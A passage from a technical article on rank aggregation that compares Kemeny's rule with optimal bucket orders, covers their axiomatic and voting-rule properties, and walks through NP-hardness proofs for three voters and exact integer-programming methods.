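| a and b tied, then c | 1.0 | 4.5 | 2.33 | 4.5 |
| b, then a and c tied | 1.4 | 5.5 | 2.33 | 4.5 |
| all three tied | 1.4 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 4.5 |

The optimal bucket order for P is a b | c. It ranks b above c, which is the unanimous preference, and ties a with b. This means a must also rank above c, although the share for a over c is only 0.6.

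For Q, all three shares round to one half, so the single bucket is optimal, with D = 1.0 against 2.67 for each Kemeny ranking. This is a point in favor of the bucket order problem, which gives one answer that treats the items alike, while Kemeny's rule leaves a choice among three. The bucket order problem doesn't always have one answer, though. Most of the PrefLib datasets that Aledo and colleagues used in 2018 have four voters, each a search engine. With four voters, a 3 to 1 split falls exactly on the threshold, so ordering the pair and tying it add the same amount to D.

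For a symmetrical cycle like Q's, a strict order beats the single bucket only if each of the three shares is above 7/8. Ballots cannot produce such shares, because the three average at most 2/3, but other data, such as match results, can. If a beats b in nine matches out of ten, b beats c in nine and c beats a in nine, then the order a, b, c has D = 2.2 and the single bucket has D = 2.4.

### Testing it as a voting rule

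In P, a is the Condorcet winner and three of the five voters rank it first, but the optimal bucket order ties it with b. In other profiles, the optimal bucket order ties every candidate. If 51 voters submit a, b, c and 49 submit c, b, a, every pairwise share is 0.51 or 0.49, so the single bucket is optimal, with D = 0.06 against 2.94 for a, b, c. In the Oakland school director election, all three winning shares were below 0.52, so the optimal bucket order ties Hutchinson, Resnick and Manigo, with D at about 0.03.

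One advantage of the Oakland result is that, unlike the median, it is the same whether blank lines are treated as tied for last or as last in an unknown order. A tie counts one half in the pair order matrix, and one half is also the natural value for an unknown order, so both conventions give the same matrix.

A Condorcet winner can also end up strictly below an item it beats. Take P and add an item d that every voter ties with c, so that three ballots are a | b | c d and two are b | c d | a. Item a still beats every other item by 3 to 2, but the optimal bucket order is now b | a c d, with D = 1.6, against 1.8 for a b | c d. Compared with a tie, putting a above c or d adds 0.6 to D for each pair, while putting b above a adds 1.0. Putting a above c alone therefore adds less than putting b above a, but putting a above both c and d adds more, 1.2. Adding d, a clone of the losing item c, has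 moved a, the first choice of three of the five voters, below b.

An optimal bucket order can also tie two items that every voter ranks in the same order. Suppose one voter submits a, b, c, d and another submits c, d, b, a. Both put c above d, and they disagree on the other five pairs. A single bucket holding all four items gets only the pair c and d wrong, so its D is 1.0. Any bucket order that puts c above d must also separate a from at least one of them, and the same is true of b, so its D is at least 2.0. The optimal bucket order therefore ties c with d, whereas every Kemeny ranking of these two ballots keeps c above d.

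Optimal bucket orders also fail reinforcement, the requirement that two electorates with the same result should keep it when they merge. Suppose ten voters submit these ballots: one votes c d | a | b, five vote a | b | c d, and four vote b | c d | a. Item b gets shares of 0.4 against a and 0.9 against each of c and d, and all the other pairs split evenly. The optimal bucket order is b | a c d, with D = 1.6 against 1.8 for the single bucket. If ten more voters submit the same ballots with a and c exchanged, their result is also b | a c d. Among all twenty voters, b's shares are 0.65 against a, 0.65 against c and 0.9 against d, so the optimal order ties all four items in a single bucket, with D = 1.4 against 1.6 for b | a c d.

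This happens because opposite opinions cancel when the electorates are merged. The penalty for putting b above a is larger in an electorate where most voters prefer a, but tying them instead reduces the penalty by the same amount however large that majority is. Merging the electorates brings both of b's weak pairs into the range where a tie has a small penalty. This cannot happen under Kemeny's rule, because a ranking's score in the merged electorate is the sum of its scores in the separate ones.

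These defects are serious for an election, and they arise largely because the thresholds are so wide. A 70 percent majority would be a landslide in most elections, but here it is too small to separate two candidates.

### What the axioms cover

Cook, Kress and Seiford (1986) gave the distance its own axiomatic basis in *An axiomatic approach to distance on partial orderings*. They considered rankings in which a voter may order two items, tie them or not compare them. They stated seven conditions, most of them close to Kemeny and Snell's, and proved that only one distance satisfies all seven. It represents each ranking by a matrix with 1 for an item above another, 1/2 for a tie, and 0 in both directions for a pair that the voter did not compare. The distance between two rankings is the sum of the absolute differences between their matrices.

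The proof extends the argument that a tie is halfway between two opposite orders. A missing comparison is also halfway between the opposite orders, and another condition makes it as far from a tie as from a strict order. With two items and a smallest positive distance of 1, the opposite orders are therefore 2 apart, and any other two different rankings are 1 apart. For complete rankings, this distance is the Kemeny–Snell distance in its original unit.

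Aledo and colleagues cite this theorem in their 2018 paper as a characterization of D, but it characterizes D only as a distance between two bucket orders. A pair order matrix that combines several voters is a table of shares and usually not a bucket order, so the theorem does not cover a ranking's distance to it. One can extend D to many voters by averaging the distances, which gives the median ranking, or by averaging the matrices, which gives the optimal bucket order. The two extensions are identical when there is only one voter, so axioms about pairs of rankings cannot determine which one to use.

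Young and Levenglick's theorem does not help either, since it concerns rules that return strict rankings. The optimal bucket order treats all voters alike and all items alike, but nobody appears to have published a set of conditions that singles it out as a way of combining votes, as Young and Levenglick's conditions do for Kemeny's rule. Such a set could not include unanimity or reinforcement, because the optimal bucket order fails both, as shown above.

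### Choosing for the voters or describing them

Romano and colleagues classify the optimal bucket order as the solution to a problem with a different goal. They credit their example of a 51 to 49 split to D'Ambrosio, Mazzeo and colleagues (2017), in *A differential evolution algorithm for finding the median ranking*. The two problems have not always been distinguished so sharply, even by the same researchers. In *Median constrained bucket order rank aggregation*, D'Ambrosio, Iorio and colleagues call the optimal bucket order problem a recent description of the problem that Kemeny and Snell had already stated. That is true only if the result may not contain ties, and neither group had that case in mind.

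The objection is strongest when the voters have to live with the result. For the 51 voters who submit a, b, c and the 49 who submit the reverse, a three-way tie is at distance 1.5 from every voter, while a, b, c is at an average distance of 1.47, so the tie doesn't satisfy the voters any better. It scores well under D only because the voters' opposite opinions cancel out before the distance is measured.

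*Algorithms for finding orders and analyzing sets of chains* (Ukkonen, 2008) presents bucket orders as a structure for summarizing sets of orders. When the aim is to describe the table, the tie is more accurate. Someone who sees a, b, c would guess that all the voters prefer a to b and be wrong by 49 percentage points, while someone who sees a tie would guess an even split and be wrong by one point. But a reader may take the tie for indifference, although the voters in the example all have definite preferences that conflict.

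Sampling error is another reason to report near-even splits as ties. If the 100 voters are a random sample from an evenly divided population, they will split 51 to 49 or wider 92 percent of the time, so a 51 to 49 split is weak evidence for ranking a first.

This argument supports some threshold, but not one fixed at 3/4. If ten voters split 7 to 3 on a pair of items, the population could easily be evenly divided, since an evenly divided population gives a split at least that uneven about a third of the time. If 10,000 voters split 7,000 to 3,000, there is no real doubt about which item most of the population prefers. The optimal bucket order ties the items in both cases, because it depends only on the shares.

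The fixed threshold makes more sense for the fossil sites. An entry of 0.7 there estimates the probability that one site is older, and sampling more orderings would only make the estimate more precise. A researcher who considers an unresolved pair a quarter as bad as a wrong order would order two sites only when this probability is above 3/4, the same threshold. Practical needs can also favor groups. Aledo and colleagues mention experts who can only sort alternatives into ordered categories, and decision makers who prefer a grouped ranking to an artificial strict one.

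### Several bucket orders instead of one

A single bucket order can be very coarse. In one of the PrefLib datasets with ten items, the best one that Aledo and colleagues found in their 2025 paper ties nine items ahead of the tenth. The paper proposes returning a set of b bucket orders with weights w1 to wb that add up to 1. It calls this the optimal set of bucket orders problem, and the aim is to minimize

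D(w1 × B1 + … + wb × Bb, C).

The bucket orders are thus averaged into one table, which is then compared with C. Minimizing the weighted sum of the separate distances, which is how the paper's introduction first describes the general idea, would never improve on a single bucket order, because giving all the weight to the best one would always be optimal.

In the paper's example, 60 percent of people prefer chicken and fish to fruit and nuts, and 40 percent prefer the reverse. Every pairwise preference between the two groups of foods is 0.6 or 0.4, so the optimal bucket order ties all four foods, with D = 0.8. Two bucket orders, one for each group of people, reproduce the matrix exactly when weighted 0.6 and 0.4. If 90 percent of people prefer chicken and fish, the optimal single bucket order matches their preference, again with D = 0.8, whereas the pair of bucket orders includes the minority's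 preference with a weight of 0.1.

Aledo and colleagues look for such sets with a random local search. It starts from random bucket orders and changes them by moves such as merging two buckets, splitting one or moving an item. After each change it adjusts the weights by trial and error and keeps the new set if D has not risen. They ran 10,000 steps on each of the 14 datasets, for one bucket order, for two with equal weights and for two with free weights.

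On average, the distance for two bucket orders with equal weights was 61 percent of the distance for the best single one. With free weights, it was 42 percent. Freeing the weights reduced the distance on 12 of the 14 datasets. On a dataset with three items, the distance fell from 0.66 for one bucket order to 0.35 for two with equal weights and 0.18 for two with free weights. For four with equal weights, it was 0.11. The search does not guarantee optimal solutions, and with ten items there are about 5 × 10¹⁵ possible pairs of bucket orders, so the distances for pairs may be too high.

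However, a better fit was to be expected. When the weights are free, allowing another bucket order can never make the optimum worse, because its weight can be zero. The experiments measure only the distance to the matrix that the sets were fitted to, and Aledo and colleagues leave the decision maker to judge whether the improvement justifies using more bucket orders.

They also suggest that each bucket order in the set can represent a community of voters, but the matrix often contains too little information for that. If half the voters submit a, b, c and the other half c, b, a, every share is one half and a single bucket fits perfectly, so the method would not reveal the two camps. Even when several bucket orders are needed, the optimal set may not be unique. The dataset with three items has three different optimal sets, each made up of four equally weighted bucket orders.

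Methods that work on the ballots themselves do find such camps. *k-Kemeny* looks for k rankings that minimize the total distance from each voter to the nearest one. *Diversity, Agreement, and Polarization in Elections* (2023) relates it to a classic problem of placing facilities near customers. With k = 2, k-Kemeny returns a, b, c for one half of the voters and c, b, a for the other, at a total distance of zero. When only the pairwise shares are available, as with published tables of comparisons, the set of bucket orders is the remaining option.

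## Why these problems are hard to solve

To prove that a problem is NP-hard, one shows how to translate each instance of a known NP-hard problem into an instance of the new one, which is called a *reduction*. An efficient algorithm for the new problem would then solve the old one as well.

The hardness proof for Kemeny's rule uses feedback arc set, an older problem that asks whether reversing at most L arrows can remove every cycle from a given directed graph. A Kemeny ranking corresponds to the lightest such set of arrows in the majority graph, so an algorithm for feedback arc set also finds Kemeny rankings. To prove hardness, one must instead start with an arbitrary graph and find ballots that have it as their majority graph.

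### Turning a graph into ballots

David McGarvey showed in 1953 that such ballots always exist, as long as no two items have arrows in both directions between them. His construction uses two voters for each arrow x → y. One ranks x first, y second and the other items after them in any order. The other ranks those other items first, in reverse order, and puts x and y last. Both voters rank x above y, but they disagree on every other pair, so together they give x a margin of 2 over y and change no other margin.

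John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard. They used a reduction from feedback arc set, the problem of deciding whether removing at most L arrows from a directed graph can leave it without cycles. The reduction builds a set of votes in which a beats b by 2 votes if the graph has an arrow from a to b, and candidates with no arrow between them tie. A ranking's Kemeny score is then the sum of the smaller vote counts over all pairs, plus 2 for each arrow the ranking reverses. The graph therefore has a feedback arc set of at most L arrows exactly when some ranking scores at most 2L above that sum.

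If all ballots are strict, the margins are all even when the number of voters is even and all odd when it is odd. Bernard Debord proved in 1987 that this is the only restriction, so any margins of equal parity come from some profile. Odd margins can be built by starting with any one ballot, which gives every pair a margin of 1 in one direction or the other. The amount still to be added to each margin is then even, so McGarvey's pairs of voters can supply it.

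### How many voters it takes

McGarvey's construction uses two voters for every arrow, so it does not show that the problem is hard for a search site that merges the results of four engines. *k-Majority Digraphs and the Hardness of Voting* (Bachmeier, Brandt and colleagues, 2017) describes how later researchers reduced the number of voters to the order of n/log n, where n is the number of items, and showed that it cannot be reduced below that order in general.

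No fixed number of voters is enough to produce every graph, because as items are added, the number of possible graphs grows faster than the number of ways to choose the ballots. With 19 items, there are about 3 × 10⁵⁰ ways to choose three ballots but about 3 × 10⁵¹ ways to draw one arrow between every pair of items, so three voters cannot produce all of these graphs. Three voters are already too few with eight items, where 96 of the 6,880 different graphs with an arrow between every pair need more than three.

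Five voters can produce far more graphs. Bachmeier and colleagues found that five voters are enough to produce every such graph with up to ten items, and more than eight million random ones with twelve. The counting argument shows that some graph with 42 items needs more than five voters, but the only specific examples they found have over 600 million items. Proofs for a few voters therefore have to start from graphs that those voters can produce.

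With one voter, the ballot is the Kemeny ranking. With two voters, either ballot is a Kemeny ranking, because by the triangle inequality no ranking's total distance to the two ballots can be less than the distance between them.

Dwork and colleagues showed in 2001 that the problem is already NP-hard with four voters. They first split every arrow a → b in two by adding a new item e in the middle, so that a → e → b. Any cycle that used the old arrow now uses both halves, and reversing one half is enough to break it, so the smallest number of reversals needed to remove every cycle stays the same.

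Four ballots can produce any graph split in this way. The first lists each original item followed by the midpoints of its outgoing arrows. The second reverses the order of these groups and of the midpoints within each group, but keeps each original item first. These two ballots agree only that each original item is above the midpoints of its outgoing arrows. The third and fourth ballots put each original item just after the midpoints of its incoming arrows, and again the order of the groups and of the midpoints within them is reversed between the two. They agree only that each midpoint is above the item its arrow leads to.

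Take the cycle 1 → 2 → 3 → 1, with midpoints x, y and z. The four ballots are

- 1, x, 2, y, 3, z
- 3, z, 2, y, 1, x
- z, 1, x, 2, y, 3
- y, 3, x, 2, z, 1

Each of the six half arrows wins by 3 to 1, and the other nine pairs split 2 to 2. The original proof contained a minor error, which Therese Biedl, Franz Brandenburg and Xiaotie Deng corrected in 2009.

Adding two voters with exactly opposite rankings raises every ranking's score by the same amount, n(n − 1)/2, and so leaves the Kemeny rankings unchanged. Hardness for four voters therefore implies hardness for every larger even number of voters, but this argument does not cover odd numbers.

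### Why odd numbers were harder

The construction for four voters depends on tied pairs. An odd number of strict ballots never produces a tie, so the majority graph is a *tournament*, a graph with an arrow between every two items. In 1992, Jørgen Bang-Jensen and Carsten Thomassen asked whether feedback arc set stays NP-hard on tournaments. Noga Alon, Vincent Conitzer, and Pierre Charbit with colleagues independently proved in the mid-2000s that it does.

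Conitzer's proof uses explicit tournaments, and Bachmeier and colleagues showed that seven voters can produce a slight variant of them. One voter's ranking agrees with most of the arrows. The other six voters form three pairs. The two voters in each pair agree on a limited set of arrows and cancel each other out on the rest. Together, the pairs add 2 to the margin of exactly those arrows that the first voter reverses, so every final margin is 1.

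This settled the question for seven voters and every larger odd number, but left three and five unresolved. Dwork and colleagues had noted in 2001 that the case of three was open. Conitzer's tournaments could not settle that case because, as Peters points out, three voters cannot produce some simple examples of them.

In July 2026, Peters and Madarasi independently proved that Kemeny's rule is NP-hard for three voters. Adding opposite pairs of ballots extends the result to five, so the problem is easy for one or two voters and NP-hard for three or more. The difficulty appears as the number of items grows, since for any fixed number of items one can simply score every ranking.

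### Peters's reduction from Max Cut

Peters starts from *Max Cut*, an NP-hard problem. Its input is an undirected graph, made of points called vertices and edges that join pairs of them. The task is to divide the vertices into a left group and a right group so that as many edges as possible are *cut*, meaning they have one end in each group. In a triangle, for example, at most two of the three edges can be cut.

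The reduction turns the graph into a tournament in which every margin is 1, so minimizing the Kemeny score means finding a ranking that contradicts as few arrows as possible. Rankings of the tournament encode divisions of the graph's vertices, and the lowest score among the rankings for a division is lower when the division cuts more edges.

**Vertices.** Each vertex gets six items, A to F. Each item beats those that come after it in the alphabet, with three exceptions: D beats A, E beats B and F beats C. Among the 720 possible orders of the six items, exactly two overrule only three arrows, and all the others overrule more. The two best orders are

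- A, B, C, D, E, F, which stands for a vertex in the left group
- D, A, E, B, F, C, which stands for a vertex in the right group

No order can overrule fewer than three arrows, because the tournament contains three cycles, no two of which share an arrow: D → A → B → D, E → B → C → E and F → C → D → F. Any order overrules at least one arrow in each. A second set of three cycles also has no shared arrows: D → A → C → D, E → B → D → E and F → C → E → F. An order that overrules only three arrows must overrule exactly one in each of the six cycles, so each overruled arrow must belong to a cycle from both sets. Only six arrows do, and just two choices of three among them cover all six cycles. Each choice leaves a single possible order, so no other order overrules only three arrows.

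Each edge gets two items, ℓ and r. Their arrows to and from the six items of an endpoint are set so that the place that overrules the fewest arrows for each item depends on the endpoint's group. The table gives the number of arrows overruled there.

| Edge item | Endpoint in the left group | Endpoint in the right group |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ | 0 | 1 |
| r | 2 | 1 |

For the endpoint with the lower number, for instance, only A beats ℓ. In the order A, B, C, D, E, F, placing ℓ just after A overrules no arrows. In the order D, A, E, B, F, C, placing ℓ after A overrules the arrow from ℓ to D, and placing ℓ before D overrules the arrow from A to ℓ.

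A ranking can place each edge item at either endpoint, whichever gives the lower penalty. If the edge is cut, ℓ goes to the left endpoint with a penalty of 0 and r goes to the right endpoint with a penalty of 1, for a total of 1. If both endpoints are in the left group, the total is 0 + 2 = 2, and if both are in the right group, it is 1 + 1 = 2. Cutting an edge therefore always lowers the total penalty by exactly 1.

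For this to work, the two endpoints must be equally good places in all other respects. Peters numbers the vertices and draws arrows from lower-numbered vertices to higher-numbered ones, so that their groups of six items appear in order in any ranking with a low Kemeny score. For an edge between vertices i and j, with i smaller, the edge items beat every group between i and the midpoint (i + j)/2 and lose to every group between the midpoint and j. Moving an edge item right from i raises the score until the midpoint, then lowers it back to its original level by j. Every position outside the two endpoints' groups gives a higher score.

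In the construction so far, the best ranking might put some vertex's six items in a worse order because doing so allows better places for the edge items. To prevent this, Peters replaces each of the six items with a block of M items, where M = 1000(v + 1)⁴ and v is the number of vertices. The items in a block have the same arrows to everything outside it, and a result of Conitzer's implies that there is a best ranking in which every block stays together.

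Putting two blocks in the wrong order now overrules M² arrows, and misplacing an edge item relative to a block overrules M. The arrows between edge items number fewer than v⁴, which is less than M, so even overruling all of them matters less than cutting one more edge. The cheapest ranking therefore uses one of the two best orders for every vertex and, among those rankings, cuts as many edges as possible. If d is the difference between the numbers of an edge's endpoints, the total number of overruled arrows is

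3vM² + (sum over edges of (6d + 3)M) − (number of cut edges) × M + (fewer than v⁴).

Whether some division cuts at least k edges can be read from the lowest Kemeny score.

Three voters are enough to produce this tournament. The table shows how each voter orders the groups of blocks, the six blocks within a group, and the two items of an edge between i and j.

| Voter | Order of the groups | Order within each group | Place of ℓ and r |
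|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first to last | A E F B C D | in group i: A ℓ E F B r C D |
| 2 | last to first | B D F A C E | in the midpoint's group: B D F, then ℓ and r, then A C E |
| 3 | first to last | C D E A B F | in group j: C D r E A B ℓ F |

The voters split 2 to 1 on every pair of letters from A to F, and the majority always matches the tournament. For example, voters 2 and 3 put D above A, and voter 1 puts A above D. Within a block, voters 1 and 2 use the same order and voter 3 reverses it.

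The edge items get the correct arrows because two of the voters cancel out at each important place. Voter 2 lists the groups backwards and so puts ℓ and r above all of group i, while voter 3 puts them below it. Voter 1 therefore decides, and puts only A above ℓ. Similarly, voter 3 decides in group j and voter 2 in the midpoint's group.

The voters split 2 to 1 on two items of the same edge because voters 1 and 3 order them differently. If voters 1 and 3 both put an item of one edge above an item of another, then neither endpoint of the first edge comes later than the matching endpoint of the second, and the first edge's midpoint comes earlier. Voter 2 lists the groups backwards and so has the opposite order. The voters are never unanimous on a pair of edge items, so every margin in the profile is 1.

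The construction produces enormous ballots, but their length grows only as a fixed power of the number of vertices, which is efficient enough for a reduction. Peters needs the numbers of an edge's endpoints to differ by at least 6 and to have an even sum, so he renumbers vertex i as 6i and adds unconnected vertices in the gaps. A graph with ten vertices becomes one with 60, and each ballot then lists about five trillion items.

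The language model GPT 5.6 Sol Ultra found the reduction for three voters. Peters first gave it the papers on seven voters and on Conitzer's tournaments, and in under seven hours it found a reduction for five voters that needed 26 items per vertex. Given that reduction and notes by another model, Claude Fable 5, it found the one for three voters in about four hours. Peters then simplified the proof with help from both models, wrote the paper, and had the proof's correctness formalized in Lean, a language for proofs that a computer checks.

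### Madarasi's version

Madarasi's proof also starts from Max Cut and gives each vertex six blocks with two best orders, but it needs only one item per edge. It restricts the problem to graphs in which every vertex has exactly four edges. If X is the left group, then

number of cut edges = 4 × (vertices in X) − 2 × (edges with both ends in X),

because counting four edges for each vertex in X counts the edges inside X twice, and those are not cut. The reduction needs only a reward for each vertex in X and a penalty for each edge inside X. One of the two best orders overrules 2M fewer arrows than the other, because one block has two extra items, and this supplies the reward. The item for an edge costs M more when both its endpoints are in X. Together these lower the cost by M/2 for each cut edge, apart from errors too small to change the result.

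Madarasi also shows that one can efficiently compute a largest cut of the graph from a Kemeny ranking of these ballots. Finding a Kemeny ranking remains hard when the three ballots are equally far from one another and every pair of items is still split 2 to 1. Profile Q, whose ballots are a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b, is the smallest example with both properties, though it is easy to solve because it has only three items.

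### Finding the winner and checking a ranking

Deciding whether some ranking has a Kemeny score of at most k is *NP-complete*, meaning it is both NP-hard and in NP. It is in NP because anyone can confirm a "yes" by computing the score of a ranking that achieves it. Two other natural questions are not known to be in NP.

One hard problem is deciding whether a given item comes first in some Kemeny ranking. Confirming that it does requires finding a ranking with that item on top and showing that no other ranking scores lower. Edith Hemaspaandra, Holger Spakowski and Jörg Vogel proved in 2005 that this problem is complete for the class Θ₂ᵖ, meaning that it belongs to the class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. Θ₂ᵖ contains the problems that a computer could solve efficiently if it could submit one batch of NP questions and get all the answers at once. For this problem, the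 batch contains two questions for every possible score k: whether some ranking scores at most k, and whether some ranking with the given item on top does. The item comes first in some Kemeny ranking if the lowest k with a "yes" is the same for both questions.

The other question is whether a proposed ranking is a Kemeny ranking. A ranking with a lower score proves that it isn't, but nobody knows a kind of short proof that would confirm every Kemeny ranking. Zack Fitzsimmons and Edith Hemaspaandra showed that this question is complete for *coNP*, the class of problems in which every "no" answer has a proof that a computer can check efficiently.

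Madarasi proves that both questions are as hard with three voters as they are in general, even if the voters split 2 to 1 on every pair of items. The same is true of deciding whether one item precedes another in some Kemeny ranking, or in all of them.

Other ranking rules also lead to hard problems with few voters. When all margins are 1, Kemeny's rule gives the same rankings as Slater's rule, which minimizes the number of overruled majorities regardless of size, so Slater's rule is also NP-hard for three voters. Peters notes that the hardness proof for Squared Kemeny, which minimizes the sum of squared distances, adapts from four voters to three. Ranked pairs is easy to compute when ties between equal margins are broken in a fixed way, but Bachmeier and colleagues show that with eight voters it is NP-complete to decide whether an item can win under some way of breaking them.

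### The two-thirds threshold

The problem is easy if more than two thirds of the voters are on one side of every pair, because sorting the items by majority then gives the only Kemeny ranking, as shown earlier. Madarasi proves that this limit is exact. For any fixed number of voters m ≥ 3, if the larger side of every pair is guaranteed to have at least s voters, the problem is easy when 3s > 2m and NP-hard otherwise. With 100 voters, it is easy when every majority has at least 67 votes and NP-hard when the guarantee is only 66.

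To produce hard profiles with m voters and majorities of size s, Madarasi takes 2s − m copies of each ballot in a hard three-voter profile and adds 2m − 3s pairs of opposite ballots. For 100 voters and majorities of 66, that means 32 copies of each ballot and two opposite pairs, or 96 + 4 = 100 ballots. The voters then split 66 to 34 on every pair of candidates, and the Kemeny rankings are the same as for the original three voters. The construction works for any s above m/2. If the voters split evenly on every pair, the problem is trivial because all rankings have the same score, but it is NP-hard if they may split either evenly or with m/2 + 1 votes on the larger side.

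The threshold is a guarantee about all profiles of a given kind, so a profile with many narrow majorities can still be easy if those majorities contain no cycle. Limiting which ballots voters can submit does not always make the problem easy. Peters cites a 2022 proof by Bruno Escoffier, Olivier Spanjaard and Magdaléna Tydrichová that the problem remains NP-hard when voters and items are points in a plane and each voter ranks the items from nearest to farthest.

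### Allowing ties does not make the median easier

Allowing ties does not make a median ranking easier to find than a Kemeny ranking when the tie penalty p is at least 1/2. If the ballots are strict, some strict ranking is always among the best results, and replacing each bucket with whichever of two opposite orders of its items disagrees less with the ballots turns any median with ties into a Kemeny ranking. The problem is therefore NP-hard for three or more voters.

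Finding a median remains easy with two voters, even if their ballots contain ties. The distance is a metric for these values of p, so by the triangle inequality either ballot is a median.

A smaller tie penalty p can make the three-voter profiles of Peters and Madarasi trivial. When a pair is split 2 to 1, following the majority adds 1 to the total penalty and a tie adds 3p. If p is less than 1/3, the tie adds less for every pair, so a single bucket with all the items is optimal. For p between 1/3 and 1/2, these arguments do not settle whether the problem is hard.

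### Hard cases for bucket orders

According to Aledo and colleagues, Gionis and colleagues proved that the optimal bucket order problem is NP-hard in the paper that posed it. The problem is hard even when the table contains only 0s and 1s outside the diagonal. Such a table describes a tournament, for example the results of a competition in which every two players meet once.

Putting a pair in the order the table gives adds nothing to D, the total difference from the table. The opposite order adds 2, because the table counts each pair in both directions, and a tie adds 1, the average of the two. So if a bucket's items are ranked in any order and then in reverse, at least one of the two rankings gives a D no higher than the bucket did, as with the median. Some optimal bucket order is therefore a strict ranking, and its D is twice the smallest number of arrows that must be reversed to remove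 every cycle. Finding such a ranking means solving feedback arc set on a tournament, which is NP-hard.

Ballots cannot produce these hard tables. If strict ballots give every pair a share of 0 or 1, the voters agree on every pair and have all submitted the same ranking. The proof therefore shows that the problem is hard for general tables of comparisons, but not that it is hard for votes.

The profiles that make Kemeny's rule hard are trivial for the bucket order problem, so they can't be used to show that it is hard. In the three-voter profiles of Peters and Madarasi, every share is 2/3 or 1/3. Both values lie between the thresholds of 1/4 and 3/4, so a tie is the best choice for every pair. The optimal bucket order is therefore a single bucket, as it was for profile Q. With n items, its D is n(n − 1)/6.

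How hard it is to find the optimal bucket order for a tournament therefore depends on where the tournament comes from. If Peters's tournament records the results of single matches, all the shares are 0 or 1 and the problem is as hard as Max Cut. If three voters produce the same tournament, the optimal bucket order puts everything in one bucket.

A single bucket is also optimal in the profiles with more voters. In the profile with seven voters, every pair splits 4 to 3. In the one with four voters, pairs split 3 to 1 or 2 to 2, and the largest share, 3/4, is exactly on the threshold. Adding pairs of opposite ballots only moves the shares closer to one half.

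If the share of voters on the larger side falls in the same range for every pair of items, one can use it to compare the two problems.

| Larger share, for every pair | Kemeny's rule | Optimal bucket order |
|---|---|---|
| from 1/2 to 2/3 | NP-hard | one bucket |
| above 2/3, up to 3/4 | the ranking by majority | one bucket |
| above 3/4 | the ranking by majority | the ranking by majority |

The last row holds because majorities above two thirds cannot form a cycle, so a single ranking can order every pair by majority. Above three quarters, ordering by majority is also the closest choice for each pair.

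A hard profile for the bucket order problem must therefore contain both pairs with a share above 3/4 and pairs with a smaller share. Profile P, with shares of 1, 0.6 and 0.6, is a small example, since no bucket order makes the best choice for all three of its pairs. With three voters, a hard profile would have to contain both unanimous pairs and pairs on which the voters split 2 to 1.

With two voters, Kemeny's rule is easy because either ballot is optimal. This reasoning does not carry over to bucket orders, where neither ballot need be optimal. If the ballots are a, b, c and c, b, a, a single bucket has D = 0, while each ballot has D = 3. In general, the table for two voters has a definite order for each pair on which they agree and one half for every other pair. The optimal bucket order has to balance tying pairs on which the voters agree against ordering pairs on which they disagree.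 The known results for Kemeny's rule do not show whether this is easy, or how many voters are needed to make the bucket order problem hard.

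## Computing exact solutions

Finding a Kemeny consensus or an optimal bucket order is NP-hard, but an algorithm may find the best ranking for a particular set of ballots and prove that no other ranking beats it, often within seconds.

### Searching sets instead of rankings

Scoring every ranking repeats a lot of work. Once we know which items fill the first k places, the order among them has no effect on the cost of the remaining places. Let best(S) be the fewest disagreements with the voters that any order of the items in S can have. Some item x comes last in that order, so

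best(S) = minimum over x in S of [best(S without x) + votes for x over each other item in S].

A computer can find the best ranking of each subset of the items, starting with single items and working up to the full set. Twenty items have about a million subsets, which require about ten million steps. This takes under a second, while scoring every ranking would take 77 years. If the result may contain ties, each step removes a last bucket instead of a last item, which raises the number of steps to about 3.5 billion. The same method finds the optimal bucket order, because its cost is also a sum over pairs. Each additional item doubles the number of subsets, so forty items have about a trillion.

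If the voters largely agree, most of these sets can't occur. Let d be the average Kendall tau distance between two ballots. At least one ballot has an average distance of at most d from the ballots, so a Kemeny ranking does too. Moving an item by k places takes at least k swaps of adjacent items. An item's place in a Kemeny ranking therefore differs from its average place on the ballots by at most d.

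Whether an item belongs in the first k places is therefore uncertain only if its average place is between k + 1 − d and k + d. In a Kemeny ranking, all these items stand between places k + 1 − 2d and k + 2d, so there are at most 4d of them. For each k, there are then at most 2^(4d) = 16^d possible sets of items in the first k places.

Nadja Betzler and colleagues published an algorithm of this kind in 2009. It is a *fixed-parameter algorithm*: its running time grows exponentially only with d, and as a fixed power of the rest of the input. With d = 3 there are at most 4,096 sets for each k, however many items there are. The algorithm helps only when the ballots are nearly identical. If they are random orders of 100 items, d is about 2,475.

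### The integer program for strict rankings

For larger problems, people usually write the task as an *integer program*, a list of linear conditions on variables that must be whole numbers, and give it to a general solver such as Gurobi or Xpress. For Kemeny's rule, each ordered pair of items has a variable x(a, b), which is 1 if a comes before b and 0 otherwise. The solver minimizes the sum over pairs of

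x(a, b) × (votes for b over a) + x(b, a) × (votes for a over b),

subject to x(a, b) + x(b, a) = 1 for every pair and

x(a, b) + x(b, c) + x(c, a) ≤ 2

for every three items, in both directions around the circle. The last condition excludes cycles of three items, and with them all longer cycles. With 100 items there are 323,400 of these triple conditions.

A solver first lets the variables take any value from 0 to 1, instead of only 0 or 1. This *linear relaxation* is much easier to solve, and its minimum can't be higher than the original problem's. If the solution consists of 0s and 1s, it is a Kemeny ranking. Otherwise the solver picks a fractional variable, sets it to 0 in one branch and 1 in another, and discards any branch whose lower bound exceeds the score of a ranking it already has.

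Profile Q has the ballots a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. Following all three majorities would give a score of 3, but the triple condition limits total agreement with them to 2 units out of 3, even in fractional solutions. Each missing unit adds 1 to the score, so the relaxation gives 4, which is the Kemeny score.

The cycles also give lower bounds directly. *Lower Bounds on Kemeny Rank Aggregation with Non-Strict Rankings*, by Akbari and Escobedo, describes a method that Conitzer, Davenport and Kalagnanam developed in 2006. The method starts with the sum of the smaller counts over all pairs. For each cycle, it adds the smallest margin in the cycle to the bound and subtracts that amount from the margin of every arrow in the cycle, so that no part of a margin counts twice.

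In Monjardet's example with seven voters, the smaller counts add up to 12. There are two cycles of three items, a → c → b → a and d → c → b → d, and each has margins 1, 3 and 3. Both contain the arrow from c to b, whose margin of 3 is large enough for each cycle to add 1 to the bound. The bound is therefore 12 + 1 + 1 = 14. The ranking c, b, a, d scores 14, so it is a Kemeny ranking. To adapt the method to ties, Akbari and Escobedo score all 13 bucket orders of the three items in a cycle. They then add to the bound the difference between the lowest of these scores and the sum of the lowest scores for the three pairs taken separately.

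### Allowing ties

Only two changes are needed to allow ties. The variable x(a, b) is now 1 if a comes before b or ties with it, so a tie sets both x(a, b) and x(b, a) to 1. The conditions become

x(a, b) + x(b, a) ≥ 1 and x(a, b) + x(b, c) ≤ 1 + x(a, c).

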